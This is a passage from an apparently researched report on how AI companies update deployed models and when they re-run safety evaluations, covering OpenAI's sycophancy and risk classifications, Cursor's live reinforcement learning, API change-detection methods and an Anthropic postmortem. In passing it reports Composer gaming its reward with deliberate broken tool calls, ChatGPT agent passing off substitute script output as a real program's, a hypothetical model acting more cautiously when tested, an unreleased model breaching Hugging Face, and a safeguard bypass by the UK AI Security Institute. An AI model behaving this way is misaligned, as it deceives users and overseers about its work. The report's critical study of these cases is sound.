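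OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce small updates, but the release notes usually omit their limitations. The January lapse affected capability as well as style. OpenAI deliberately reduced thinking time at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, Extended, which people choose for harder questions. For more than three weeks, Extended users got less computation than before under the same model name and setting.

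OpenAI handled the August 2026 update much more thoroughly. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explained what had changed and who would receive it. The new model went only to ChatGPT's ordinary chat service, while the company's programming and work products kept the old one. Two models were therefore in use at once as "GPT-5.6 Sol", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them as the July and August versions. OpenAI has continued to publish such documents, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026.

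### Whether the new tests would catch it again

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer a week later and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

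These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scoring system detects. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks less blatant flattery is a real improvement for now, but worries that training against flattery will eventually make it harder to notice.

OpenAI's later system cards give more attention to mental health. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* (November 2025) added pre-release checks for signs of delusion and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August 2026 card include simulated conversations about such problems, but neither has a heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it privately. But sycophancy also includes praise for a bad business plan, which may not involve mental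 health at all, so the published tests don't fully replace a sycophancy test.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports large improvements on tests of emotional reliance and mental health between the versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025. The share of acceptable responses rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly, and ordinary users would have seen a smaller improvement.

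Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI now blocks releases over bad behaviour, because there is little public record of releases that never happen. But the August 2026 update shows how the company handles conflicting evidence. The new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to reassuring results from users than to a warning from another check. This time, though, the trial looked for bad responses as well as for what users liked, and OpenAI disclosed the warning on the day of release.

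### What critics found missing

Simon Willison found the April account "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller one, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had no test for sycophancy, and hoped it would now have a test for every goal in the Model Spec.

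Mowshowitz was harsher in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He was stunned that OpenAI hadn't already treated warnings about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and wanted the expert testers to have a veto unless someone could persuade them their worries were mistaken. He also objected that OpenAI was adding a test for the failure it had just had, when it needed to look for failures that nobody was measuring. He quotes John Pressman, who thought outsiders still knew too little about the training to tell a careless mistake from a much deeper problem.

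Mowshowitz's most important objection is that OpenAI promised only to give long-term satisfaction more weight, not to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward. The GPT-5 card says that OpenAI trains the model's router partly on which responses users prefer. That is a more limited use than rewarding the responses themselves, but approval still influences which model answers a question.

OpenAI's commercial incentives haven't changed much either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it watches whether they return because that shows ChatGPT is useful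 to them. But users can return for flattery as well as for useful advice, and the version that OpenAI withdrew in April had also done well on that measure.

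## Risk levels reached without a new generation: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, sets risk thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, the company must strengthen its safeguards. ChatGPT agent, a product that combined a model with a browser and other tools, was the first release that OpenAI treated as reaching the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. GPT-5.3-Codex, an incremental release in the GPT-5 series, was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

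### What "High" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

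| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

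A "novice" is anyone with basic relevant technical training. OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as models improve.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. If the scores pass preset levels, or if other evidence is worrying, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for closer study or recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

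### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined the web research of deep research and the visual browser of Operator, two earlier products, and added a command line and access to users' files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the underlying model as a new one in the same family as o3, so tools and training could both have contributed to the agent's results.

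OpenAI ran most of the biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result | What the tools contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-answer questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing | Browsing seems to help, but o3 had it too |
| 350 questions on problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models | No visible gain |
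| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% | Unclear, since some answers may be online |
| Questions on practical know-how | Above a strong PhD scientist's 63%, below the experts' combined 80% | Some gain from browsing |
| Ten questions needing a thorough literature search | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | Probably much of the gain |

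SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied the ten literature questions and picked ones that o3 usually got wrong. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would still have got at least four right about 5% of the time, so this small test is suggestive evidence. OpenAI doesn't state whether o3 could search the web in this comparison, so it's unclear exactly how much of the gain came from the browser and how much from the model's skill in using it.

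SecureBio found more broadly that the agent performed at about o3's level, except on tasks that required finding and analysing several sources, where it did better. SecureBio thought this improvement gave malicious users some qualitatively new help. In a test of obtaining a pathogen, the agent also got past an error that had stopped earlier models. But when it couldn't install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

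The product seemed to change during the tests. The agent had been making long chains of searches and calculations, but then it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, so a tester who started that day would have thought it less capable.

OpenAI also asked contractors with scientific training outside biology to answer quizzes about producing anthrax and the poison abrin. Their average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large benefit and found none, so a smaller one remains possible. The contractors used a pre-release version of the product, so the trial was partly a test of its safeguards.

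OpenAI acknowledged that the results don't establish that the agent met the High threshold. Its stronger argument was that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several recent increases could together take a model across the threshold, even though each "may appear minor". The agent performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity and AI research, so OpenAI didn't raise its level in those areas.

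Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", according to the GPT-5 system card. Anyone who waited for the new generation would have learned of the move to High after a model treated as High had already reached users.

### The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had warned in advance of the crossing to High in cybersecurity. Its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, placed that model below High but said OpenAI expected others to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI also judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026.

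According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold", a score that serves as an early warning.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system | No material difference | No material difference |
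| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, on known flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Automating a whole attack | Cyber Range, on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough, but doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. The three-point difference on CVE-Bench is about three of 102 attempts.

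The Cyber Range gain is more impressive. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. It failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, but OpenAI had since removed an unintended weakness from that scenario. These counts alone aren't conclusive, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. It is better evidence that, in one scenario, the model found a modified program on the network, figured out how it worked and exploited it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

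This improvement seems to have come mainly from the model rather than from new tools. OpenAI gave the models a similar command line and hacking programs, and both Codex versions could summarise their earlier work to keep going on long tasks. The firewall scenario was designed for a model with a browser, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without one by probing the network service directly.

Outside tests were less clear. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%. It also beat the new model at finding and exploiting flaws, by 80% to 72%. Irregular didn't use the same harness for every model, which may account for some of the differences. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the company's hardest scenarios, which require planning and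 adaptation over many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High label "a conservative deployment posture".

### What OpenAI meant by a precaution

In both cases OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but added the safeguards because it might have. This approach requires safeguards whenever evaluators can't rule out a dangerous ability, which is sensible when their tests are imperfect. OpenAI considers passing the three cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks are simpler than real ones and lack active defenders.

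The amount of doubt that should trigger the safeguards depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If leaving a High model without safeguards were 19 times as harmful as adding them to a model that isn't High, OpenAI should add them whenever the chance of High exceeded 5%. OpenAI hasn't published any such number, so "cannot rule out" remains a matter of judgement.

Public accounts tended to leave out the uncertainty behind these classifications. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT agent's classification meant the model *can* give novices meaningful help. Sam Altman also left it out when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

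The precautions affected how people could use both models. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI scanned all traffic for dangerous biology, blocked some answers and banned users who sought help with weapons. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it asked people who often used the riskier hacking abilities to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company also sends suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, even when the user has chosen GPT-5.3-Codex.

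The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a general way around GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. It worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI's own testers found six such methods, but the company released the model anyway, arguing that it had other layers of protection and would fix the problems.

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High before OpenAI had proof that the model reached that level. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, was less favorable. The framework requires strong protection against theft at the High level, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether OpenAI claimed to have it.

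The first High classification in cybersecurity also exposed a disagreement over what the framework required. Its table calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own, before large-scale use inside the company. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The table's description of the risk partly supports that reading. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it couldn't reliably measure whether a model met this condition.

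### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

Less than seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for the first time, but unlike GPT-5.3-Codex, this model belonged to a new generation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for the unreleased Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

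OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had not yet classified Astra as Critical on the same basis, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which reported that the August assessment was preliminary. OpenAI tightened security and paused Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements while it continued testing. A Critical classification would also have more serious consequences for the company, because its framework requires it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

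OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the rewrite was still in progress, after a separate unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

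The new generation was a useful signal in Astra's case, but OpenAI based its August classification on internal tests of a model the public couldn't yet use, not on the version number.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI published the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of each release. It had released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan on 2 February 2025, but didn't publish the system card until 25 February, when it extended access to cheaper plans.

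In that card, OpenAI said it had run its safety tests before the first launch and more tests between then and the wider release. This answers the charge that it skipped testing, but doesn't explain why early users had to wait three weeks for any results. The results mattered because OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. In April, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", and listed deep research among the releases for which it had done so.

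OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to programmers on 14 April 2025. It reported that the model solved 54.6% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't have a separate system card. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in May that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3.

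Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the main way AI companies tell the public what safety tests they have run. Thomas Woodside, of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the added danger was small, since it released the stronger o3 with a card two days later. But GPT-4.1's 21-point gain was larger than the gain between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic published an addendum. Calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" compares it with the best models available and doesn't directly show how close it was to a fixed risk threshold. A short card with a few results would have let outsiders check OpenAI's judgement.

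### Which updates OpenAI must evaluate

The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1's release. OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach when it published a separate framework for its legal duties. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a risk threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

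- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent, including an important one used only inside the company, that substantially advances what AI systems can do;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature or the release of its weights, if it makes the earlier reports out of date;
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

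The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The rule is broad enough to cover almost everything in the preceding sections, including new tools and upgrades that keep an old name. Its weakness is that OpenAI has to judge the size of a gain before it knows whether the full tests are required. A small automated test on every update would help, but the framework doesn't clearly require one for updates that OpenAI expects to be minor. The framework also has no numerical trigger or time limit, and Anthropic has used both in its policy.

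A footnote makes the problem of small steps worse. If a model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions it fine-tunes or compresses from that model, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible when the original model was far below the threshold, but if it was only just below, a minor improvement could be enough to reach High, as OpenAI argued about ChatGPT agent. The exemption would be safer if it also depended on how close the original model was to the threshold.

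Under the exemption for existing safeguards, once OpenAI has protections for a model rated High in biology, a successor at the same level may need no new biology assessment. OpenAI still repeated several biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it was already treating as High in biology.

OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only "major deployments", a term it doesn't define, so it can test an update under the framework without publishing what it found. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, argues that the document is a weak commitment because it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

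OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra, a decimal release, as an example of a model it held back. These reviews don't depend on the version number, but they will catch changes to a model already in public use only if OpenAI repeats them for each new checkpoint.

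## Updates every few hours, and how outsiders detect unannounced changes

Fully reviewing every new checkpoint becomes hard when a company releases several a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released checkpoints that often for two of its own models. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks.

### How Cursor retrains a model in use

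Cursor began with Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns programmers' reactions into a reward for reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 points if the programmer accepts it and loses 0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

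0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore earns most by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

This kind of training needs fresh data because the calculation works only with reactions to suggestions from the weights Cursor is currently adjusting. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to get the data for the next one. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

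By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint through Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to the company.
2. Its software records how users respond, over billions of tokens, and converts their responses into rewards.
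3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor replaces the old checkpoint with the new one, and the cycle starts again.

Cursor also releases named versions, such as Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May. Users discovered that Cursor had made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor hadn't mentioned this at launch, an omission one of its founders called "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's announcement of the next version, *Composer 2.5*, named Kimi K2.5 as the base.

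### How much the loop improved the models

Cursor made all the published measurements of these gains. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make suggestions, the total number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from withholding bad suggestions. Programmers benefit from fewer distractions, but this is mainly a change in the model's behaviour and doesn't show that it can write better code.

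For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran A/B tests and reported that:

- the model's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often;
- users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies;
- response delays fell by 10.3%.

Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many checkpoints or days of training produced these gains. Its tests also measure whether edits last and users are satisfied, which is close to what the training rewards, so they may miss the same problems the training does, as OpenAI's A/B tests did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

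The checks before each release are better at catching a sudden failure than a slow decline. Suppose each checkpoint were 0.1 percentage points worse than the last at spotting security flaws, starting from a 50% success rate. Detecting one such drop would take almost four million attempts with each version. At one checkpoint every five hours, the total loss would reach 10 points in three weeks. Cursor could detect the decline by testing against a checkpoint from a month earlier, but Jackson and colleagues mention only comparisons with the previous version.

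Live training also gave Composer ways to earn a better reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the resulting fall in edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

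Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training because real users want the job done, provided that the reward captures what users want. Cursor's reward did not fully do so, as it did not penalize Composer's questions until the company's staff intervened. Simulated training has the same problem. The Indian Express reports that Cursor warned Composer 2.5 was more prone to reward hacking because it was trained on artificial tasks.

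### Whether learning in use makes safety tests expire

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing the weights ensures that evaluators test the same model that the public will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that this process no longer works if a model keeps learning from its users. Users would then get a long series of versions that evaluators had not tested.

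The essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns for six months. If security researchers discuss software flaws with it, CodeBot may get better at exploiting them. If honest users object when it refuses a request, it may learn to refuse less often. It may also come to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than at other times. Safety training isn't stored in a separate, protected part of a model's weights, so later learning can overwrite it.

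Composer doesn't quite fit this description, because Cursor still trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys each checkpoint, though every five hours instead of every few months. Since the checkpoints are fixed, Cursor can save each one, return to an earlier one if something goes wrong, and work out when a fault first appeared. Fixed checkpoints also help with another worry raised in the essay, that a model under constant evaluation would learn to pass the tests. An evaluator can test a copy of a frozen checkpoint without feeding the results into training.

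Composer could still get better at hacking or refuse fewer requests from one checkpoint to the next, and Cursor's published checks might not reveal it. CursorBench measures software engineering, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any tests for dangerous abilities or refusals.

Outside evaluators would also struggle to keep up. In the ten hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed to get around GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, Cursor could release two more checkpoints. Any outside report would therefore describe an old version. One round of training on coding feedback probably changes little that matters for safety, so a report that is a day out of date may still be useful. That assumption is much less safe after several hundred rounds.

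The essay says that such learning hadn't reached frontier models at scale, and its author thought it was still fairly far off. Composer is a specialised model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the company cares only about software engineering inside its own product. But the gap with frontier models may be closing, since The Indian Express reports that Composer 2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in tests. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) announced that the deal gives it far more computing power for training. The announcement doesn't say whether Cursor will update larger models in the same way.

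The essay proposes a "drift bound", which would require a new evaluation whenever a deployed model moved more than a set distance from the version evaluators had tested. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals survive each update, but says the tools for this don't exist yet. Researchers have already developed ways to measure the distance between two models' outputs, mostly to catch companies that change a model without telling customers.

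### Comparing two sets of answers

Companies often serve models to other people's programs through an *endpoint*, an address that accepts a prompt and returns the model's answer. Several companies may offer the same open model, and some save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that a customer can run without the company's help:

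1. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from a reference. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights, run on the tester's own computers. For a closed model, it can be earlier answers from the same endpoint.
3. The tester compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
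4. The tester averages the matches within each set and between the two sets, then calculates a distance: *D* = (matches within the reference) + (matches within the endpoint) − 2 × (matches between them).
5. The tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates *D*. If very few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

If answers from the same source match in 20 places on average, and answers from different sources match in 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sources were serving the same model in the same way.

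Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, such as quantizing a model or adding a hidden watermark to its output. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also usually detected 42 steps of fine-tuning on code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests a tester doesn't need to guess which subject an update affected.

In summer 2024, researchers including Percy Liang tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. Each test cost less than $1. Liang had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and says the company didn't see the results before publication. The results show that the same model name could mean different things at different companies, but not how often any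 company had changed its model.

### Cheaper tests that need only one token

The 2024 test needs hundreds of answers, so checking an endpoint every hour becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method that works on some endpoints. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these endpoints return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these numbers.

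The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes different requests together, so the tester repeats the request and averages the results for each token. The tester then compares the averages from two periods and shuffles the results as before to see whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. In trials, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the 2024 test.

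Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but no provider confirmed any of the changes. Two providers refused to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At the average rate for all providers, they would have found about six, so those endpoints were probably more stable than most. This is some reassurance for programmers who request a model by its dated name. The result doesn't apply to ChatGPT, where OpenAI can change much more than the model.

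Most endpoints don't reveal token probabilities; only 23% of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues checked did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next one. A model set to minimum randomness normally gives the same first token every time, even after a small update, but with a border input it switches between the two tied tokens. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

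To find border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are equally likely, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. Later, the tester sends five of them three times each and looks for prompts that now give the same answer every time, a sign that the two tokens are no longer equally likely. One prompt is not enough, because even if the tokens are still equally likely, it will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

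| Method | What the tester must be able to see | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at about GPT-4.1's prices | Results on live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers | Full answers | $146 | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Tracking probabilities | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs | One token | $2.20 | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days |

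Together AI's public changelog independently confirms one of the eight changes in the last row. It shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

### Why a different model may not be a better one

A change in a model's output doesn't show whether the model has become more capable. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate link. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between two endpoints' accuracy scores, and it didn't show which endpoint was better. Two models could also produce very different outputs and be equally bad. For example, Perplexity's version of one Llama model wrote incorrect code, while a heavily quantized copy wrote nonsense.

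Some changes don't affect a model's abilities. Chauvin and colleagues flagged one endpoint where the probabilities had stayed the same but the tokens' text had changed, probably because of a superficial fault in converting between tokens and text. The formatting marks that GPT-4 began putting around its code in June 2023 could also have triggered such a test.

These tests can miss important changes too. If a company gives a model a better browser, a tester who queries the model directly will see nothing new. A cut in thinking time, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, might leave the first token unchanged. A dishonest provider could recognise a monitor's repeated prompts and send them to the original model. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* makes this harder by avoiding recognisable patterns of requests, but the tester needs an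 authentic copy of the model for comparison, which rules out most closed models.

A drift bound based only on such distances would therefore be unreliable. It could trigger new safety tests after a harmless change in style and allow a small but dangerous gain in hacking ability. With a product like Composer, a sensitive detector would correctly report a change after almost every update, several times a day. Cheap tests are more useful as alarms for models that are supposed to stay the same, though someone still has to measure what the new version can do after an alarm.

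### Three faults that made Claude worse

Between August and early September 2025, some users found that Claude had become worse, although Anthropic had not updated the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August, with the main fix on 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
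| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a flaw in software that prepares programs for Google's chips | From late August, with fixes on 4 and 12 September | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out, certainly in Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly in other models |

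Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault was also very hard to find while it affected so few requests. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passed 70% of a set of tests, and every misdirected request failed. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score would fall by about half a point, and a tester would need over 100,000 attempts each before and after the fault to have a good chance of detecting it. With 16% affected, the score would fall by 11 points, and about 290 attempts each before and after would be enough.

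About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the first fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their later messages in the same conversation then tended to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. An outside monitor would have needed to start many separate conversations to get a fair sample. Because Claude's weights are private, the monitor would also have needed answers from before 5 August for comparison.

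Reports of poor answers began in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's public status page, reported that the company had identified the causes. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 in the worst hour (on 31 August) and again in late September might have mistaken the repair for an upgrade.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders cannot check this directly, but the company's account of the faults is unusually detailed. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use, and asked users to keep reporting problems because its own tests might not be enough.

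## Anthropic's rules on when to test again, 2023 to 2026

A company that frequently updates its models can't run weeks of safety tests on every version, so it needs an *evaluation trigger*, an event or a length of time that requires it to test again. OpenAI's rule depends largely on its staff's judgement of how much an update has added. Anthropic set numerical limits in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in 2023. It has since lengthened one limit and dropped another.

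### The three-month deadline

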